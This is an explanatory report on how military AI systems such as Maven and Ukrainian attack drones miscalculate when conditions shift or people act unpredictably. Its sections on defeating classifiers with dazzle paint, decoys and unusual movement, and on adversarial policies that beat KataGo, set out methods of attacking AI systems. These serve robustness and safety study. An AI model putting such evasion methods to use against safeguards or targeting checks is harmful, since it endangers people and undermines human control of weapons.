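# Miscalculation by military AI when battlefields change and people act unpredictably

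## What do military AI systems decide, and what counts as a miscalculation?

Military artificial intelligence is software that does part of the work of fighting, such as finding objects in pictures, sorting reports, choosing targets and weapons, and steering weapons. Most of the newer software learns from examples. Engineers give a program thousands of labelled images or texts and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. An armed force then runs it on new material. Automatic air defences have existed for decades, but the everyday use of learned software in targeting is much more recent. The US war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 has been its largest test so far.

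Opinion is split on whether AI improves military decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said during the war on Iran that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare (2026) reports his remark alongside critics' concerns in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. By contrast, the Global Challenges Foundation claims in its overview of the risks, *Artificial Intelligence*, that using AI in military decisions makes miscalculation between adversaries more likely. Neither claim is supported by a measurement. Judging between them requires knowing what these systems produce and defining miscalculation strictly enough to apply the term to a particular case.

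### Four kinds of system

Image recognition software takes pictures from satellites, drones or ground cameras and labels what they show. Each label consists of a box around part of the picture, a word such as "truck", and usually a confidence score. It doesn't include who owns the truck or why it is there. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes, yellow boxes appear over live video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. Analysts can then confirm or reject each label. The case for automating this step is strong, because no armed force has enough analysts to look at every image. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

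A decision-support system takes in those labels and many other inputs, then recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) classes Maven as one of these systems. The work it supports runs in a fixed order: find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those that are not lawful and valid, rank the rest, assign them to units, and fire. Maven draws on radar signals, drone and satellite imagery, and intercepted communications. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) adds troop records and the state of supplies to that list. The version that US Central Command ran in 2024 had 179 data sources.

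Maven's user sees detected targets on a map. Clicking on a target brings up the aircraft or launchers that could hit it, ranked by an algorithm, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Palantir, the data-analysis company that built Maven, became the project's main industry partner after Google left in 2018 following staff protests.

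Formally, people make every decision, but before anyone clicks, Maven has already chosen which of many thousands of objects to mark, ranked the targets, and recommended a launcher. A person can reject a bad recommendation, but it is much harder to notice a target, or a school, that never appeared on the screen.

Once switched on, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action, instead of only recommending targets to a person. Air defence systems are the oldest example. They compare each radar track's speed, height and course with criteria that operators set beforehand, and in automatic mode they fire guns or missiles at tracks that match. Many of these systems follow hand-written rules and involve no learning. Attack drones that steer themselves over the last stretch are a partial case. A pilot picks the target on a video feed, and onboard software tracks that patch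 of the image and steers the drone towards it, even after jamming has cut the radio link. Nobody can then correct the drone if the lock slips from a tank to the car beside it. These drones fall short of the full definition because the pilot selects the target, but drones that also choose the target meet it.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, take in text and produce text, such as a summary, an answer or a plan. Klare reports that commanders have used one inside Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. The model was Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon barred the company in a dispute over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then turned to Anthropic's competitors.

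A false statement in good official prose looks just like a true one, so errors in AI-written text can be hard to spot. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises an example from the Iran war, based on four anonymous sources. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports, and the report circulated. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials went back to the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

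### How widely armed forces use Maven

About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026. A senior Pentagon official told a conference that the figure was over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its order covers. Some NATO allies also use the system, and Adamowski (2026) reported in November that Poland had signed a contract for it (*Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Maven's uses are also spreading beyond targeting to areas including logistics, force readiness and budget data (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

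With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before. Over 38 days the total reached 13,000, or roughly 340 a day. Probasco found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to go further, to 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, on whether to take or dismiss a target.

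All of these figures measure volume. A count of targets struck does not show how many of them the system or its users had identified correctly, and CSIS gives no error rate to support its judgement that Maven speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor". It is also hard to find out who is responsible for the software. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was directing the Maven programme when Vincent asked in November.

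### The decision cycle and the person's place in it

Officers often describe combat decisions with a cycle that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised: observe, orient, decide, act. Observing means collecting information, and orienting means interpreting it in light of what one already knows and expects. The action that follows the decision changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Boyd argued that a side that completes the cycle faster acts while its opponent is still responding to a situation that no longer exists.

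Maven most clearly speeds up observation. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that before such tools his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. But labels and rankings are interpretations, so the software also does part of the orienting. An error made at that stage passes unmarked into the decision and the action.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. The news site OODA Loop describes an early example in *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). At an army base in North Carolina in 2020, a program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, and a message went to a rocket launcher only after soldiers confirmed the choice. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. Ships' defences can run this way because time is so short. A missile that skims the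 sea at 300 metres a second may come over the horizon 27 kilometres out, which leaves 90 seconds to detect, identify and shoot it down.

The difference between having an operator in the loop and on the loop matters most when the operator does nothing. If the operator is inattentive or overloaded, an attack that needs their approval is held up, but an attack they can only veto goes ahead.

### Three estimates that can be false

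Commanders misjudged battles long before military AI existed. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz gave two reasons that are still used to organise the subject, friction and uncertainty. Friction is the mass of small troubles, such as a late messenger or a flooded road, that make even simple things difficult in war and that no plan can list in advance. Uncertainty arises because commanders act on reports, many of which contradict each other and even more of which are false. Sensors and software are mainly meant to reduce uncertainty. They do less about friction, and they add some of their own when data links drop or nobody updates a database.

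In this report, a miscalculation is a decision that goes wrong because it rests on a false estimate of what is there, what people intend, or what will follow. Studies of war have long drawn similar distinctions. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) uses "misperception" broadly, to cover wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudged reactions. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) distinguishes misreading an adversary's capabilities from misreading its intentions, and adds that states also misread third parties. Both works are about governments, but a platoon or a program faces the same questions. This report makes one adjustment, counting other people's reactions as part of what will follow because they come after the act.

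A malfunction occurs when equipment fails to do what its makers built it to do, as when a gun jams, a program crashes, or a missile loses a fin. Image recognition software that labels a tractor as a rocket launcher may be working as designed, because such software is right only some of the time, but a strike on that tractor is a miscalculation. If the preliminary US account is right, the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, was also a miscalculation, because intelligence maps failed to show that a building on a former military base had become a school. The distinction is less clear when a broken sensor feeds false data into working software. It is probably best to call that a malfunction that caused a miscalculation, since both the sensor and the decision need attention.

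A deliberate unlawful order involves no false estimate. A commander who orders a building destroyed knowing that it is full of civilians has understood the situation correctly, and better software would not have prevented the deaths.

Knowingly taking a risk is harder to classify. Suppose an officer fires only on identifications marked 90% certain. If that figure is accurate, about one target in ten will still be the wrong one, and the officer knows this. Firing may be reckless or illegal, but it isn't a miscalculation, because the estimate was correct. If such identifications turn out to be right only 60% of the time, the officer has miscalculated. A system's calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and a person who relies on a confidence score has little else to base a decision on.

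### One vehicle at a checkpoint

In a hypothetical case, a white pickup truck approaches a military checkpoint at dusk. It is 300 metres away and travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, so it will arrive in 18 seconds. A camera on a mast feeds an image-recognition program, and a decision-support system compares the result with recent intelligence.

To help the soldiers identify what is there, the program draws a box around a truck and labels it "vehicle with mounted weapon". The weapon is an irrigation pipe, lashed to the cab and sticking out over the bonnet. Poor light or a lack of farm trucks in the training images could cause this error. In the exercises that Probasco studied, soldiers saw an algorithm's performance drop as the weather changed. The intelligence may also mislead the soldiers, because a three-day-old report of a stolen white pickup is accurate but concerns a different truck.

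They also need to know what the driver intends. The truck is not slowing down. The driver could be a suicide bomber, but he may also have failing brakes, have missed the sign, or have a bleeding child on the back seat. The camera measures speed and direction, which are the same in every case. Even a perfect identification of the truck and the pipe would not establish what the driver intends.

The decision also depends on an estimate of what will follow. A soldier fires a warning shot, assuming that an innocent driver will stop. The driver mistakes it for an ambush and accelerates, which looks like proof of an attack. If the soldiers shoot to kill, some rounds may hit the houses behind the truck, and the driver's relatives may later take up arms. Holding fire also has consequences, and they are worse if the truck does contain a bomb.

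Sentries with only binoculars can make all of these errors, but software changes how the errors connect. The errors are not independent, because once the screen labels a pipe as a mounted weapon, a truck that keeps coming looks like an attack and a warning shot seems to waste time. A soldier in the loop may read the label before looking at the truck, and may then trust it over what he sees, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. If the checkpoint's gun is automatic and the soldier is only on the loop, he has to recognize the pipe and reach the switch before the 18 seconds are up.

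## Why does accuracy fall when the battlefield changes or the enemy adapts?

A program trained on few examples of farm trucks may mistake an irrigation pipe for a gun, as in the checkpoint example. Such mistakes become more common when an army moves its software to another country, when winter comes, or when the enemy repaints its vehicles. The cause is distribution shift, the engineering term for a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those in which it is used.

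### What a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as photographs, which it handles as long lists of numbers. The program is a formula with many settings, which engineers adjust during training until its answers fit the labels. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares the result to a curve drawn through known points. The curve stays near the truth where the points are dense, but it still returns an answer in the gaps, where no points constrain it.

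Developers measure accuracy on images they held back from the training collection. A score of 95% on that test applies to the battlefield only if the battlefield looks similar to those images.

Training strengthens whatever features separate the tank pictures from the rest, even those that have little to do with tanks, because nobody gives the classifier a definition of a tank. Suppose every tank in the collection stands on pale sand in strong sun, and a drone photographed each one from the side. The hard shadow, the track marks and the dark outline against the sand all help to predict the label, so the classifier comes to depend on them. Snow hides the track marks, cloud removes the shadow, and jungle replaces the pale background with a dark one. A camera directly overhead shows a rectangle instead of the long profile and barrel. A tank that has lost its turret lacks the part that best distinguished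 it from a truck. A soldier who knows how tanks are built and used can reason from what is left, but the classifier has only the pattern it learned, so it is more likely to make a mistake when part of that pattern is missing.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with overhead photographs of Houston, Russia and Germany. A model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily find them in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is very different. The paper also describes software that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains but began to fail in 2020 because the pandemic changed people's habits. A decision-support system that forecasts an enemy's supply movements could fail in the same way.

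The program also doesn't recover by itself. Stadelmann and his co-authors point out that developers fix the settings before release and that almost no deployed system keeps learning. A sentry who has mistaken a pipe for a gun will look harder at the next pipe, but a classifier will repeat the error until someone retrains it.

### Why stated confidence can stay high

Most classifiers convert raw scores into percentages that must add up to 100. If the only possible labels are "missile launcher" and "truck", raw scores of 4.0 and 1.8 become 90% and 10%. The standard conversion depends only on the gap between the scores. A grain silo seen from above may resemble neither label but still produce the same gap, so the screen will show "missile launcher, 90%". That figure means the image fits one label much better than the other, and is no evidence that either label is right.

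The US Air Force saw this problem in a test of an experimental targeting program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* is the original account. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanted view. It then had to find several in data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said its accuracy on the second set was "maybe about 25 percent", although its stated confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data for the low accuracy.

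Some later accounts make this result sound firmer than it was. Air Force Times wrote in March 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", whereas Defense One describes a trial of an experimental system. Simpson's numbers were also spoken approximations, with no count of the images behind them. Even so, a gap of 65 percentage points is far too wide to be rounding, and this kind of failure matters to a commander because the confidence score did not show that anything had changed.

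Makers of driverless cars fill gaps in their training data by collecting more pictures of things like pedestrians and streetlights, which are easy to film from every side. Russian and Chinese missile launchers are harder to film, according to Defense One, so military developers increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones they have.

Engineers can also rescale a system's confidence scores to match its accuracy, for example when it is right only 70% of the time that its score is 90%. The correction depends on the images used to set it, however, so one based on clear weather may be badly off in fog. Other methods run several models side by side and treat disagreement as a warning, or flag unfamiliar inputs. Stadelmann and colleagues accept that these techniques help, but note that many need a lot of extra computing and specialist skill, that existing products often lack them,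 and that none rules out an error made with high confidence.

### From a worse classifier to a worse decision

A fall in accuracy does more damage when real targets are rare. In an invented example, a district has 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. In good conditions, the software detects 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. That makes 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 48% of alerts are right. In bad conditions, detection drops to 60% and the false alarm rate rises to 5%. That makes 60 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so about 11% are right.

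| Illustration: 100 military vehicles among 10,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 60% detection, 1% false alarms | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 60% detection, 5% false alarms | 60 | 495 | 11% |

The middle rows show the effect of each change separately. Missing more tanks hardly affects how far a user can trust an alert, but a rise in false alarms from 1% to 5% makes alerts far less trustworthy. Yet armed forces and manufacturers usually publish only detection rates and not false alarm rates.

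The share of alerts that are correct depends on the mix of vehicles as well as the software. If 5,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were military, as on a road that an invading army has filled, the bad-weather system would give 3,000 correct alerts and 250 false ones, so 92% of its alerts would be correct. The same program could therefore be useful against an armoured column but dangerous in a market town, where most vehicles are civilian.

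Whether to fire on an alert also depends on the stakes. In a second illustration, a correct strike has value B, a wrong one does harm C, and holding fire counts as zero. If the target is genuine with probability p, the expected value of a strike is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive only when p exceeds C/(B + C). An army that considers a wrong strike 19 times as bad as a correct one is good (C = 19B) should fire only when p is above 95%.

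Now suppose the screen shows 96%. If that figure is accurate, the expected result is 0.96B − 0.04 × 19B, a small gain of 0.2B. If the true figure is 60%, four in ten such strikes would hit the wrong target, and the expected result is 0.6B − 0.4 × 19B, a loss of 7B. The officer applied a sensible rule correctly, but because the score was overconfident, the expected loss is 35 times the gain the officer calculated.

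Holding fire can also do harm. If the harm from leaving a real target alone is D, the threshold falls to C/(B + C + D). For a ship with a missile coming at it, D may be as large as C, and if both equal 19B, the crew should fire at anything scored above 49%. Scores that are too low are then dangerous, as well as scores that are too high, because the crew could hold fire on a real missile and lose the ship.

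### Maven in desert, jungle and snow

The most quoted figures on Maven's accuracy are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. According to Air Force Times's summary of the data, Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. People also see less well in those conditions, but there is no matching figure for the analysts, so the data don't show how much of the drop is specific to Maven.

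Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026, told The Wire China that once the algorithms worked tolerably in desert conditions, US forces tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy "completely collapsed to 30 percent" or lower, she said. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, puts the earlier accuracy in Afghanistan at 70%. The earliest versions had been much worse. In Somalia in 2017 they labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan a year later they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

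In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell intact tanks from tanks without turrets, so they couldn't judge whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The US team collected satellite pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the software, and scores began to recover. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the retraining happened overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery "took time". Both can be true, since a training run can finish overnight once people have gathered and labelled the pictures.

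Gathering and labelling images is slow, and a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled ones. Maven's managers first asked service members to volunteer as labellers, but some got so bored that they scrawled expletives on the images. The US agency that oversees part of the project now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. The team judged about two dozen of the more than 1,500 algorithms that existed in 2021 and 2022 to be fit for Ukraine.

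The Ukrainian figures are now dated, but Project Maven has had the same problem at sea. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to photograph Chinese ships, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can pick out a Chinese destroyer. But ocean spray on the lens of a small drone boat could still make the software lose the ship it was tracking, Manson said in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Despite the enormous amount of new data, she said, accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be".

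None of this shows that people would do better overall. Maven's team struggled to compare the system with human analysts, partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy and partly because no group of analysts could cover the same ground. Missing a person is as much an error as reporting a tank that isn't there, and in one case Maven was clearly better at spotting someone. As US forces prepared a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. Maven found him in less than a second on the same footage.

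The review of Manson's book also reports a figure that deserves more attention than the percentages. Long after it arrived in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. An area ten kilometres by ten would contain about 1,000 false marks. The system was designed on the assumption that analysts would discard them, which they can do if they have time. The figure does not measure how well they do this, nor does it include errors such as the out-of-date target record at Minab, which better image recognition would not have corrected.

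### Drones that steer themselves in Ukraine

The most recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where success rates look very different. Ukrainian attack drones increasingly steer themselves over the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked. According to a report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, autonomous navigation raises the drones' hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80% (covered by Breaking Defense, 2025). The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes modules for this kind of steering, claims a rise from 20% to 80% in one brigade, a preliminary figure he gave to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. RBC-Ukraine (2025), citing Le Monde, reported that the company's module takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres and that all of the first ten test launches hit.

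The seller supplied some of these numbers, and ten launches is a very small sample. But the direction of the difference is credible, because the comparison is with drones whose pilots lose the radio link just before impact. For the same reason, the figures are weak evidence of the software's judgement. The pilot has already decided that the object is a tank, and the software only has to keep tracking it. If the pilot chose a car by mistake and the drone followed it, the figures would count that as a success.

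Distribution shift also affects drones that have already locked on to a target. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels and lose it when a vehicle drives into shadow or behind trees. The Fourth Law says its main advance was to recognise the object itself through such changes. A drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the systems his unit tried coped badly with vehicles moving over uneven ground, and he called the technology "raw, unfinished". In a demonstration in western Ukraine that The Kyiv Independent watched, light rain blurred an attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for some 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually reached the target car.

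Performance drops when software also has to find the target. Ukraine's Defence Ministry reported in 2025 that its Avengers platform, which searches drone video for Russian equipment, could identify about 70% of it and needed 2.2 seconds per object. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do* repeated the figure in October 2026. It comes without a false-alarm rate, so readers can't work out how many alerts are right. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are under camouflage. Air Force Times also carried the article. He thinks automatic targeting works well in a massive offensive where vehicles are in the open. That fits the armoured column calculation, since targets there are easier to see and far more common.

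A lawful strike also requires more than identifying the kind of object. Bondar told The Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a person but cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She partly blames the cheap analogue cameras that recorded most of Ukraine's footage. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said an operator makes the final decision to strike.

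Air defence is the easier case. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025. The threshold for striking is low because few other objects in the sky resemble a Shahed, a miss usually hits nobody, and a Shahed that gets through may destroy an apartment block. Onboard software can also react when a newer Shahed dodges or the wind gusts, without waiting for a delayed video signal to reach a pilot.

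### How fast armies retrain their models

As far as published accounts show, no deployed Ukrainian system adapts by itself during a battle. A person still has to modify and retrain a drone's model before it can work in a new or complex environment, according to the Institute for the Study of War's June 2025 assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The drones can therefore adapt only as fast as people can collect and label footage, train and test a new version of the model, and load it on to thousands of drones.

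Ukraine has shortened the chain by adding new training data every day. Its drones along the front generate more than 50,000 video streams a month. In 2026 the Defence Ministry opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure service where companies can train and test models on battlefield data. Foreign developers also want this data. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) describes plans by the firm Enabled Intelligence to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage.

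More data alone will not keep a system accurate when the battlefield changes. A drone trained on half a million hours of data from Ukrainian fields may perform very well there but rather poorly over a strait in the Pacific. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that combat data is also scarce to begin with, and that enemy deception skews what there is.

### When the enemy causes the shift

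An enemy, unlike the weather, looks for the conditions in which the software fails and creates them on purpose.

In June 2026, after Ukraine stepped up AI-assisted attacks on supply vehicles, Russian trucks began to appear in zebra stripes, similar to the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships. Russia had already tried a similar trick on some of its most important aircraft to confuse image-matching missiles, according to The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. Classifiers often depend on a few specific features, which the stripes cover with unexpected ones. The paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). He told RFE/RL that a person sees through the disguise at once, but the classifier would need retraining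 on thousands of images of striped trucks. By then the Russians could have changed the pattern.

Russian forces may already have changed their camouflage pattern. Recent photographs show a truck with black and white swirls instead of stripes. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, said that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting to it.

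Nobody has published hit rates for painted and unpainted trucks, so how well the paint works is unknown. In RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), an expert at the London defence institute says it depends on factors including the quality of the sensors and whether a thermal camera backs up the ordinary one. Stripes do not hide a hot engine unless the paint also reduces heat. Still, the painter can move faster than the other side. A crew can repaint a truck in an afternoon, while the other side has to find enough painted trucks to photograph and cannot begin until the first ones appear. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian developers are building recognition packages that fit many kinds of drone. This sharing also helps the painter, because a pattern that defeats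 one package would defeat it on every drone that carries it.

Camouflage lowers the detection rate, and decoys increase false alerts. If the enemy adds 200 decoys to the district in the first illustration and the good-weather software flags 90% of them, it will produce 180 more false alerts. The share of correct alerts falls from 48% to 24%, although the software has not changed.

Decoys fooled people long before militaries used software to identify targets. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of Ukraine's American-made rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks, after Russian drone operators saw the dummies on video and passed on their positions. The same well-made dummy can fool both a classifier and a tired operator, and the operator may even be easier to fool if the dummy gives off no heat and the software checks for heat.

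Other disguises work only on the machine. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes one test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a detection system on Marines who walked around in front of it. Then they challenged eight Marines to approach the system without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, because it had learned to recognise people walking and the Marines no longer looked like that. This is an anecdote about one prototype, and newer systems have been trained on far more varied images. Still, the Marines beat the system without access to its code, just by having seen what the engineers were training it to detect.

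### How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Experiments on the board game Go are the best evidence that such failures can persist even in mature, capable software. Go programs have been far stronger than any human player for years. The rules never change and both sides see the whole board, so bad weather and missing data cannot explain a defeat.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They kept KataGo's settings fixed, had the attacker play it repeatedly, and rewarded the attacker for winning. The attacker could also use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though amateurs could beat the attacker.

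Players in Go capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker trapped KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. A competent human would see the danger with plenty of time to respond. KataGo misjudged the ring as safe, and its estimate of its winning chances stayed high until shortly before it lost the whole ring. As in the Air Force's missile test, the system gave a confident score on an input unlike anything in its training. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against copies of itself, and those games gave little incentive to build such rings.

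The trap also worked on other leading Go programs, which suggests that the flaw did not come from one developer's mistake. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to fix the weakness. The first was to add positions from the known attack to KataGo's training, which its developers had already begun to do. The patched program dealt well with the old attacker, but a newly trained one beat it 91% of the time. Next, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. A fresh attacker still won 81% of games against the final defender. Finally, they used a different type of neural network at the core of the program, and the attacker won 78%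 of games. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring.

Each of these defences made the next attack harder to find. But, much as with the striped trucks, the defender learned the particular examples it had encountered but not the general idea, which in Go is that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group.

A policy is a rule that determines what to do in each situation, and a fixed policy can be exploited in other settings as well as in Go. Against an opponent who keeps adapting, an attacker has to keep changing the attack. Once the policy is frozen, the attacker can search for any line of play that beats that one rule. The attacker doesn't need to be good at the game in general, because it is enough to bring about one situation in which the policy makes a mistake.

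In rock, paper, scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time gives an opponent nothing to exploit. A player who picks rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each will lose over time to an opponent who always plays paper. On average, paper wins 40 rounds in 100, loses 30 and draws 30. Always playing paper is a very simple strategy that would fail against almost anyone else. In principle, Go also has a policy that no opponent can exploit, but excellent results against ordinary opponents do not prove that a program has found it.

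Armies are harder to study than KataGo. The Go attacker played a huge number of games at no risk, whereas a Russian crew that tests a bad paint scheme may lose the truck and its driver. Ukraine can also change its software between attacks, mix several models, or add a thermal camera, and each of these makes the policy less fixed. An enemy can learn a human commander's habits too, though a commander who falls for a trick usually notices and can respond the same day. But The Kyiv Independent reports that much of Ukraine's image recognition builds on open-source programs such as YOLOv8. Russian engineers can download the same program and try thousands of patterns on it before painting a vehicle. They would not have Ukraine's retrained version unless they recovered it from an unexploded drone.

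## Can a machine tell what people intend and predict what they will do?

A program that could recognize a truck under any disguise still could not tell what the people inside will do next. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions. Gravity and air resistance determine the path of a missile once its engine has burned out, so a few radar fixes and known equations give the point of impact. For human interactions, researchers lack both accurate models and directly observed data.

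Weather obeys physical laws and instruments record it constantly, yet Probasco and colleagues note that forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. People are harder to predict because no instrument records their plans. Observers have only what a person does and says, and a pattern found in one group may not hold in another. Simulation doesn't easily make up for the missing data, because a simulated crowd is only as realistic as its makers' understanding of crowds. According to research the paper cites, few tactical or operational models that are not based on physics have been adequately validated.

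Physics can help predict what people will do, but only up to a point. A car that holds 60 kilometres an hour will cover 167 metres in the next ten seconds, whatever the driver is thinking. Software can work out which junctions the car could reach, but which one it takes, and why, depends on the driver. The same limit applies to governments. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, counting the missiles on the island could not show how far the Soviet Union would go, which was President Kennedy's central question according to military scholars quoted in Just Security, a law and security journal.

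### One movement, several intentions

Intent recognition means inferring people's aims from their actions. It is hard because people with opposite aims often move in the same way.

Suppose a drone films a man sprinting across a street towards a building. He may be a fighter heading to a firing position, a soldier trying to quit the fight, or a father whose children are inside. A person watching would want to know whether a shell had just landed, whether others were running the same way, and whether the building was a school. A raised arm could mean surrender, but people also raise an arm to throw a grenade, signal to comrades or shade their eyes. A soldier would look at the other hand, see how long the arm stayed up, and remember whether his own side had just called on the enemy to come out. A car leaving a battle may carry fighters, casualties or a family, so it matters who got in and whether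 other families left by that road that morning. US forces had to make this kind of judgment about a moving vehicle during a 2019 raid at Barisha, Syria, and they struck it.

As with the vehicle alerts, the chance that a sighting is a real threat depends on who is in the area. Suppose 2% of the men running through a shelled village are about to attack, and 90% of attackers but only 3% of civilians carry something that looks like a rifle. A running man carrying such an object has a 38% chance of being an attacker. Along a trench line where 80% of running men are attackers, the chance would be 99%. Even software that recognised running and rifles perfectly would overestimate the chance that the man in the village was an attacker if it used the trench figure there.

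Machines can supply some of this context. A decision-support system with six hours of stored video may show where the car came from, which a sentry who started his shift ten minutes ago does not know. People also tend to see intention where there is none, which Just Security attributes to evolution. But both people and machines may miss the deciding fact, such as a phone call telling the father that his son was hurt, because no camera recorded it.

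### Recognising surrender

The laws of war require attackers to judge intent. Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. That covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they do not fight on or try to escape. The ban also protects people whom the attacker did not recognise as hors de combat but should have in the circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the rule as customary law, which binds every state.

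Running away is not surrender, so an army may lawfully attack retreating soldiers. Article 42 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects the crew of a stricken aircraft as they parachute down, but not paratroopers. In both cases, whether an attack is lawful depends on why the person is moving, which an image of the movement may not show.

People signal surrender in different ways, such as raising their hands, waving a cloth, dropping a rifle or lying down. A thermal camera measures heat, so a white cloth at air temperature may hardly show. Seen from directly overhead, raised arms change a person's outline only slightly. A man lying still could be wounded, hiding or aiming, and an unconscious man cannot signal at all. The protocol bans killing an enemy by pretending to surrender, but an enemy who broke that rule could exploit a weapon that always held fire at raised hands.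 Requiring more proof before the weapon held fire would lead it to kill some people who were really surrendering.

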